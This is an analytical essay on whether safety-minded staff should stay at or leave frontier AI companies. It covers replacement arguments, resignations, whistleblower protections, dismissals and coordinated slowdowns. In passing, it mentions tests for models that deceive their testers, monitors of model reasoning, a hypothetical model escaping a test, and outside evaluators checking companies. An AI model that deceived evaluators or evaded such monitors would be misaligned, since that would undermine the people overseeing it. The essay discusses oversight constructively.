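The first claim often seems true only because each person's share of the harm is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave thinking they have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, even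 if they divide that share among many victims.

Even a small share of an enormous harm can be very large. Suppose an AI company with 1,000 researchers adds one percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people die. On average, that is 80 million deaths, or 80,000 for each researcher. If a replacement would do nine-tenths of the same work, a researcher who leaves still prevents 8,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the danger grows in proportion to the work and no rival makes up the difference.

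The second claim is harder to answer. Glover doesn't think the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", helps, because a full description of the choice has to include the replacement who is ready to step in. Development would stop if every frontier researcher resigned on the same day, but one person can't make that happen by resigning.

He looks instead at effects the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for the most useful project available. If the scientist takes the job, the rival candidate has to find other work and may not care whether it is useful. Accepting the job also makes the field a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Someone who refuses can also criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite.

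Some of these effects build on themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, one principled resignation might make the next one easier. But a spiral can also do harm inside the company, because each cautious person who leaves makes it less comfortable for the cautious people who remain.

A consequentialist George might plan to take the job and work slowly. Glover is wary of this, because someone who lives by deception in one part of life may find it hard to stay honest in the rest. An engineer who stayed at an AI company to work slowly on purpose would face the same problem. They would have to lie to colleagues every day, and the company would probably replace them once it noticed.

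Glover accepts that the excuse sometimes holds, and that an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and little hope of other work might be right to take the weapons job. Few people at the frontier companies fit this exception, because even entry-level jobs there pay very well and staff have plenty of other options.

High pay is also evidence against the excuse that an employee's departure would make no difference. A company that offers an engineer a nine-figure package evidently doesn't think the next candidate is nearly as good, though part of the money may be for keeping the engineer away from a rival. An employee who believes they are worth that much can't consistently use this excuse.

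Glover thinks a person can examine a strong moral feeling, decide it is mistaken and set it aside without losing their integrity. He also warns against assuming that a decision is right because the person who made it is admirable. We can admire the character of someone who refuses to take part in something bad and still think the refusal made matters worse.

That seems right, but it assumes the employee can predict the consequences reasonably well. An AI researcher has to guess how a rival company will behave two years from now, usually while owning shares in their own company. When the consequences are this uncertain, a firm commitment not to do certain kinds of work is more valuable than in George's case, where Williams tells us what the replacement will do.

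### Leaving, complaining and staying too long

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can push a declining organisation to improve. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives complaints time to work.

Leaving puts pressure on an organisation when the loss hurts it and it can still fix the problem. One of Hirschman's examples of leaving failing to do this is the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries, and the managers hardly suffered because public money covered the railways' losses.

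An AI company could lose its safety staff in much the same way. The people who care most about a rushed test leave first, those who remain complain less, and customers don't notice. When the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, the company disbanded the team, which had been arguing for more computing power.

Complaints carry more weight when managers need the employees who make them and think those employees might leave. OpenAI's employees had this leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. They wanted him back as chief executive, but the same method could work for a safety demand. A lone researcher has much less leverage, particularly if everyone knows that he or she feels a duty to stay.

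Hirschman also noticed that people who stay to prevent the worst can get trapped, because the worse an organization becomes, the more important it seems to keep a careful person inside. A researcher can't escape the harm by leaving an AI company, the way a customer can escape bad food by giving up on a restaurant, because the researcher still lives in a world with the company's models.

Suppose a researcher believes that they reduce their company's risk of causing a disaster by a tenth. If the risk without them would be 2%, they lower it by 0.2 percentage points. If it would be 20%, they lower it by two points, and leaving looks ten times as irresponsible. But if the risk rose that much while they were there, they may have had less influence than they thought, and they should revise the estimate of a tenth before using it as a reason to stay.

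Managers can make it more comfortable for worried employees to stay without acting on their objections. Hirschman discusses American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, listening politely and discounting whatever they said. A company that tolerates public criticism from its safety staff may be open to it, or may have given them a similar role. Employees can judge which by looking at how often an objection changes a decision about training or release.

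### Joseph Rotblat

One way out of this trap is to decide in advance what would make you leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, only because he feared a German bomb, as he said in a 1989 conversation (the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). He grew unhappy at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory, but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life. He left when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project.

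Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, and stayed. He says in *Rotblat Account* that they most often told him they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

The biggest difference is that Rotblat's rival had dropped out, whereas an American AI developer has competitors a few months behind it. His example therefore doesn't show what an AI employee should do while the race continues. His departure also wasn't a visible protest at the time. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened him with arrest if he told colleagues why he was going, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family. The project tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed home. His influence came from the decades he then spent campaigning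 against nuclear weapons, which earned him a Nobel Peace Prize.

An employee at an AI company can still copy his method. Someone who joined a careful company because its rivals seemed reckless could write down what would count as evidence that the rivals were no worse, or that the company no longer behaved differently from them.

### Two employees compared

To compare staying with leaving, an employee needs to estimate how much more they contribute than their replacement would, and how much of their work speeds the company up or makes it look safer than it is. They also need to consider what they could do elsewhere and what other people would learn from their departure.

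Safety work can speed a company up even when the researchers don't intend it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, came partly from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It then helped turn an erratic text predictor into ChatGPT. Work that makes a model follow instructions better is therefore likely to increase sales too. A test for whether a model is hiding its intentions does less for sales, but it may help the company reassure governments and customers.

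In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher who is unusually good at catching models that deceive their testers finds ten serious flaws a year. If they leave, the job stays empty for six months and then goes to someone who finds six a year. The company therefore finds seven fewer flaws in the first year and four fewer in each later year. If it fixes half of the flaws it finds, staying leads to 3.5 more fixes in the first year and two more in each later year.

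People often apply the replacement argument to the job they are leaving but forget to apply it to the new one. At METR, the same researcher might find only six flaws a year in several companies' models, because outsiders see less. But METR would otherwise have hired somebody else, who would have found four. The move therefore leads to two more flaws being found each year, and one more being fixed if the companies fix half of them.

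With these made-up numbers, the researcher should stay. Suppose instead that the company is in a hurry and fixes only a fifth of the flaws its own staff find, but still fixes half of those METR finds because METR can publish. After the first year, staying is then worth 0.8 fixed flaws a year and leaving is worth one, so the researcher should leave, even though their skill hasn't changed. Any credibility the researcher lends to a company that ignores them would strengthen the case for leaving.

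The calculation is different for a pretraining engineer. Suppose the engineer is one of 200 who contribute equally, and that after three months the company finds a replacement who is 90% as productive. The team loses about a third of one person's work in the first year, which delays its progress by roughly 14 hours. After that, it loses four or five hours a year. If the engineer joins a rival's pretraining team, the field as a whole isn't delayed.

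So the engineer's departure does little to slow AI down, but staying doesn't do much for safety either. The engineer has good reason to find work that does more for safety, either at an outside evaluator or on another team at the same company. Companies do move people between teams, as Anthropic did in November 2026. An engineer who knows how models are trained in practice might be more useful in that work than a newcomer.

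Individuals differ widely from these averages. A few pretraining researchers have ideas that save months, and losing one of these researchers could make a difference of far more than 14 hours. Some safety staff do routine checks that a capable new hire could take over within weeks. Job titles are a poor guide to how hard someone is to replace.

The signal sent by a resignation is the hardest part to estimate. An outsider might expect a safety researcher to worry, because that is their job, so a pretraining engineer who gives up a lucrative career out of fear is more surprising and perhaps more persuasive. But a safety researcher can describe tests that an engineer in another department has never seen.

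Williams dismissed this kind of effect in George's case because George wasn't prominent enough to set an example and other people had probably already made up their minds. That was fair for an unknown chemist with a new doctorate, but it is less safe to assume about a frontier developer's staff, as Jacob Coxon found in September 2026.

### What have resignations changed?

Coxon's resignation drew an extraordinary amount of attention. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that his thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune calls the two posts nearly identical and puts Leike's at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had about a million views in the first 48 hours. (A view means that the post appeared on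 someone's screen, so these aren't counts of readers.)

The attention spread beyond social media, and by September 13 Coxon was on national television. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. This obscured the fact that he had worked on pretraining, which might have made his warning more surprising.

Three people resigned with similar warnings, and one of them got more than 100 times as much attention as another. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Fortune cites a more receptive political climate, and PBS mentions the stir the companies' disclosures had caused that summer. Someone who leaves mainly to raise the alarm is therefore more likely to get a response like Sharma's than one like Coxon's.

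Executives responded to Coxon within days. According to paddo, Amodei agreed with far more of Coxon's warning than he disputed, and he published his plan for pacing the industry. Altman and Musk soon backed the call for a slowdown. Much of this was already under way, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that only hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast.

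Amodei had also signed the July statement on pacing. The day after the resignation, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) already reported that industry leaders wanted coordinated slowdowns and that legislators had tried to suspend AI progress until there was federal oversight. Amodei's plan was detailed, and he probably didn't devise it in less than a week. The resignation may have determined when he published the plan and how he introduced it, but there is little sign that it changed the content.

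The strongest evidence that Coxon's public resignation had an effect is what his former colleagues wrote. Evan Hubinger admitted in a direct reply to him that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence, and is unlikely to have written that the same day if Coxon had left quietly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* observes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but never fake. That may have made it easier for people still doing the work to agree with him.

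Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation delayed a model. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, but that was more than two months later and the company had other reasons. Other researchers also left that autumn, but nobody has shown that Coxon's departure caused theirs, although Glover's spirals would predict some influence.

The departures from OpenAI in May 2024 took a similar course on a smaller scale. Altman replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do, and within two weeks its board set up a safety committee. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike strengthened a competitor by joining Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, started a new one, Safe Superintelligence.

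In both years a chief executive largely agreed with the person who had just resigned and continued to build AI. As paddo remarks of Amodei's reply, the disagreement was never about the facts. Executives learn little from a resignation, so it can do more by reaching people who know less, such as legislators, colleagues in other departments and the public. It may also help the next critic. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". This effect would be real but very hard to measure.

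### Money, friends and self-justification

Pay is an obvious reason to be suspicious of a decision to stay. Shares are a stronger reason than salary, because they let employees profit from the growth of the company they are supposed to be judging. Staff usually receive shares in instalments, so there is nearly always another one to wait for. Someone who plans to decide after the next instalment can end up staying for years without having decided to.

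Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and they then have a strong motive to keep believing it.

Money can also make it easier to leave. Staff who became rich through Anthropic's listing will give up less by resigning than Coxon did, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they left out of fear or to retire.

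Friendship with colleagues is partly a bias and partly a good reason to stay. It is unpleasant to tell people you like that their work may be dangerous, and easy to assume that a company full of kind people must be behaving well. But colleagues can also have a fair claim on an employee's help. Glover distinguishes staying home on election day, which makes voting no harder for anyone else, from no longer helping to push a car uphill, which leaves the others with more to do. A researcher who leaves a small safety team just before a release also leaves the others with more work.

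Friends can also encourage people to leave. A researcher whose friends mostly work for safety groups and think the frontier companies are reckless may find it embarrassing to stay. Resigning brings approval, perhaps some fame, and relief from a job that makes the person feel guilty. None of these benefits lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If a careful researcher leaves and the company's tests get worse, everyone else is slightly less safe, even though the researcher may feel much better.

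Whether employees stay or leave, they tend to justify the decision to themselves afterward. Those who stay have a motive to overrate their own influence and to think badly of rival companies, as Zarkesh came to believe many people at Anthropic did. People who leave have a motive to think badly of the company and to see their former colleagues as cowards or dupes. Both groups can find plenty of support for these views, because the evidence is ambiguous and the companies' records are mixed.

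Trying to be objective won't remove these influences, but an employee can test for them. Someone inclined to stay could ask whether they would still do so if their shares became worthless. Someone inclined to leave could ask whether they would still go if nobody ever heard about it. If not, their case for leaving depends on publicity, and they should think hard about what they would say and who would listen.

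## What happens to employees who object?

Frontier companies have mostly tolerated employees who say in public that AI is dangerous, but they are much less tolerant of those who share inside information. OpenAI has dismissed several safety staff in disputes over what they shared and with whom. The law protects some reports to the authorities but gives little help to employees worried about conduct that is legal.

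### Where an objection can go

An employee who thinks a model needs another month of testing will usually tell a manager first. If that fails, they can try an internal hotline or safety committee, then the board, and finally people outside the company.

| Route | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | A test, a safeguard or a date the team controls | The manager often has the same deadline |
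| **Hotline or safety committee** | Can have people outside the team review a decision | Its members usually work for the company |
| **Board** | Can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive | Directors learn most of what they know from executives |
| **Outside evaluator** | Can check a company's claims and publish the result | Sees what the company allows and can't stop a release |
| **Regulator or legislator** | Can investigate, impose fines or write new rules | Slow, and a regulator usually needs a broken law |
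| **Press** | Can embarrass a company into changing course | The employee may breach a contract and lose the job |

The people who understand a problem best usually have the least power over a release. A manager can see right away why a test matters but can't postpone the launch, and the board, which could, may never hear about the test.

Some AI companies have written rules that let employees raise concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The following July, the AI Safety Index found that no other developer it graded had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously.

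Legislators became more interested in hearing from insiders after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days a House Democrat was calling for Congress to "act with urgency". The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Coxon had already resigned, and a serving employee who described an unreleased model at a public hearing would risk much more.

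### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox.

Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they made it harder to accept that he hadn't known. Six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

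The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees had to risk the money to find out whether the company was serious.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI reversed its policy and he didn't lose it. He later founded the AI Futures Project.

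Other employees objected to terms that might have kept them from talking to the government. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, 2024). OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. Five senators then asked the company about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News. They noted in their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same for its own employees.

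Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four serving OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

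1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money an employee had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

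The first principle was the easiest to accept, and OpenAI had largely conceded it two weeks earlier. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept. Employees would decide when the other routes had failed, and one of them might publish details that helped a competitor or a criminal. Managers might respond by telling safety staff less. But without the fourth principle, a company could accept every complaint, do nothing and still dismiss anyone who went public. As a compromise, the signatories proposed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

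OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It didn't adopt the fourth principle.

As an example, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The test broke an agreement between the two companies, but no one has shown that it broke a law.

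### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several clear violations, but didn't describe them or link them to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

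The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each had a different story:

- Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him, verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter's answer is that he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.
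- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that monitors could check it. He says that senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

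They also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI never raised it with them. More broadly, they complained that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. They argued that people would stop raising concerns and talking to outside experts if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October.

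Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who shared safety information.

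The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but they are also a common precaution among people who work on sensitive subjects. Wang's case has no obvious connection with METR, which counts slightly against the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with evaluators. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about people it has dismissed, but it could have told its remaining staff exactly which kinds of contact broke its rules without discussing anyone's case. The researchers asked for that, and it would have been an easy way to limit the chilling effect they described.

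OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and that the company was actually angry about a memo he had given the board on poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In early January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT, though the news came out only in February. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

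### Critics who kept their jobs

Many employees have criticised the industry without losing their jobs. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who endorsed much of Coxon's warning, still worked at Anthropic afterwards. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July statement on pacing.

These cases are weaker evidence of tolerance than the numbers suggest. Both companies had endorsed the July statement, and Anthropic's chief executive agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions about danger without revealing what an unreleased model had done.

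Joshua Achiam's case is a better test because he criticised his own employer's conduct. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, he wrote publicly that the company's subpoenas to non-profits that had criticised it didn't look good. He said he was writing "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI kept him. Four months later it dissolved his team and made him its chief futurist, and described the change as routine. Nobody has shown a link between his criticism and the change.

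Employees take a much greater risk when they disclose specific information than when they voice an opinion. A company can tolerate a researcher saying "we may all die" if its chief executive says similar things. A statement that a model escaped from a test last Tuesday is far more useful to regulators and far more likely to break a confidentiality agreement.

### Overruled or suppressed?

Managers have to overrule some objections, because some are mistaken and few models would come out if any worried employee could stop a release. An objection has had a fair hearing if it reached someone able to act on it, that person gave reasons for the decision, and the objector didn't suffer for speaking. Suppression means keeping an objection from anyone able to act on it, or punishing the person who made it.

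OpenAI executives appear to have overruled two employees who raised a concern months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the House Democrats, citing The New York Times, the employees warned that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, which was a bad reason to reject the warning. OpenAI later replayed the attack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. It is easier to build a monitor for an attack you already know about, but the replay suggests that the employees' warning had merit.

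The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings in its reply to their earlier letter. That is a different failing, because it kept outsiders from learning about the objection.

Better evidence of suppression would come from comparing how a company treats critics and other staff who break the same rule. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees dismisses ten people a year for mishandling information, and three of them come from a safety team of 100. Safety staff would be 2% of the workforce but 30% of the dismissals. This could be partly because safety staff talk to outsiders far more than most engineers do. A fair comparison would be with partnership or sales staff who also handle secrets in outside conversations. If they got warnings for the same conduct, that would be stronger evidence of suppression.

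It would also be worrying if internal reports fell but incidents didn't, or if there were a pattern of critics losing promotions or complaints never reaching the board. A company could give these figures to an outside auditor without naming anyone. For now, the claim that OpenAI has chilled disagreement rests mainly on what the three dismissed researchers say. They knew their colleagues well but had left by the time the effect would have begun. In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models, so people in and around the companies were still talking, at least to a reporter.

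### What the law protects

California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so an objector needs a specific legal protection. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides one for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which in most cases means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
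- a breach of SB 53 itself

To be protected from punishment, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If a case reaches court and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

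SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a pretraining engineer such as Coxon, or a contractor. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and METR and Redwood aren't on its list of recipients. An employee dismissed over messages to METR would therefore have to rely on another law, or prove that the real reason was a report to someone on the list.

The biggest gap in whistleblower protection is that much of what worries safety staff is legal. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or broken regulations, and the "Right to Warn" letter complained that many AI risks were unregulated. No law in force at the time required OpenAI to spend more than nine days testing GPT-4o or to give Jan Leike's team its computing power.

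SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which lets an employee report a broken commitment as a breach of the law. But employees can only report breaches of definite commitments, so Anthropic probably reduced what its employees could report when it turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry in February 2026.

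An employee can be protected for reporting a danger even if the company broke no rule, but the danger must be specific and substantial. That standard is hard to meet when the complaint is about missing evidence. Suppose a company skips a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An employee who objects can't point to a specific danger, because the test was meant to find out whether there was one. Unless the framework required the test, the employee may have no protection.

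New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but it will create new duties that a company can break. The state's general employment law already protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. However, most frontier research happens in California.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the House has a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has not broken a law. Dismissed employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if they haven't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

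Some older federal laws offer limited protection. Employees can report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and because Anthropic is publicly listed, its staff have the extra protection given to workers at public companies. A researcher who believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a dangerous model might use that protection. Federal law also lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

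### How the race affects dissent

Competition gives companies a reason for secrecy, and a trade secret can also be a safety problem. The leaked story about Astra concerned a technique that might make the model harder to monitor. Rivals would want to know how it worked, and safety researchers elsewhere would want to know that a leading company was using it. Balesni's work on keeping models readable depended on talking to people outside OpenAI about subjects like this. Whether fear of rivals played any part in the dismissals is conjecture. But companies do control the information, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that they alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

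The evidence about deadlines is more direct. If The New York Times reported the executives' answer accurately, OpenAI rejected a warning about monitoring because the models had to ship on time. A short schedule also makes an objection harder to accept. A two-week delay adds little to a six-month testing period but more than doubles a nine-day one, so a manager can find the same request reasonable in one year and impossible in another.

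OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up the teams most likely to object. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 and a team that advised on readiness for AGI that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. It disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026. A separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget and take a disagreement to the board, while a researcher who reports to a product manager may have to object to their own boss's deadline. Companies can reasonably argue, however, that a safety researcher who works alongside product engineers may catch problems earlier than one in a separate department.

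Safety staff have plausibly lost standing, but this is hard to measure, and competition is only one possible cause. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders after a fight over who controlled the company, and Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish. The drop in their numbers is clearer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He thought people were giving up individually, without coordinating, and a company can easily mistake such departures for ordinary turnover.

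## Can the companies slow down together?

The leading American developers could probably slow down together for some months if each could check on the others and the government allowed or required it. So far they have shared some data, admitted a few inspectors and signed voluntary commitments, but no two of them have publicly agreed to delay a model. A slowdown lasting years would have to include China, with which there has been much less cooperation.

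### What makes companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the problem when all three worked at OpenAI. In their model, a company cooperates if it spends enough on safety in the expectation that others will too, and defects if it doesn't. The companies can go on competing in every other way. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

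- it trusts the others to cooperate
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates
- it loses little when it cooperates and a rival defects
- it gains little by defecting when a rival cooperates
- it loses a lot when everyone defects

The earlier assurance game, with its 30% chance of disaster, shows how much these conditions can matter. In that game, being careful made sense for a company only if it was at least about 58% sure that its rival would be careful too. The table shows how sure it would have to be if one of its scores changed by five points.

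| What changes | Old score | New score | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 58% |
| Both being careful pays more | 0 | 5 | 41% |
| Being the only fast company pays less | −5 | −10 | 41% |
| Being the only careful company costs less | −19 | −14 | 29% |
| Both being fast costs more | −12 | −17 | 29% |

With these numbers, protecting a careful company from a rival that cheats helps more than making joint restraint more rewarding. A five-point fine on any company that doesn't slow down would help most, because it changes two of the scores. A company would then need to be only 17% sure that its rival would slow down too.

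Askell and colleagues add that if one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to respond in kind, and that the same is true of distrust. Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, but harder when they are level in the race, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, because a small betrayal could then decide who leads. Companies may also disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement, a problem that several proposals made in 2026 try to solve.

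### Outside inspectors

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan with three parts:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

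The parts don't have to happen in that order. Amodei wants developers to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want training to halt.

These embedded evaluators come first because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise they can't check. The evaluators would confirm that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. They could also settle questions like the one about Anthropic's pretraining delay, where outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had really changed its schedule.

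A frontier pretraining run uses so many chips for so long that a company would struggle to hide one from anyone who can see how it uses its computers. It could more easily hide small experiments, or a better training method that only a few researchers know about. The simplest way to cheat is to limit what the embedded evaluators see. Anthropic adopted the evaluator part of the plan on its own, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with them, but a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

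Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the critic SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill to be a real check.

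The money problem is less severe than it was. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay about 180 people $400,000 each for a year if it spent the money on nothing else. METR can't match the packages that star engineers get, but people like Joe Benton have moved there from Anthropic, so not everyone is moving in the direction Karpf expects. His point about authority is harder to answer, because more money doesn't give METR the power to stay in a company's building when the company wants it out.

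Evaluators with access to several developers would also be attractive targets for thieves. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held several companies' training schedules and security reports would have much more to lose.

A rule requiring every company to admit evaluators would benefit Anthropic a little, because it has already started admitting them. The rule would also be less of a burden on more open companies than on secretive ones. But evaluators who report only to the company they inspect would do little for cooperation, because its rivals would have no more reason to trust it than before. A short public statement, such as "this company started no pretraining run this quarter", would help rivals and reveal very little.

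### A limit on prediction

Evaluators also need something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published how well the company's models predict text and suggested that developers use such figures to set shared limits. He admitted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for common safety measures was more urgent.

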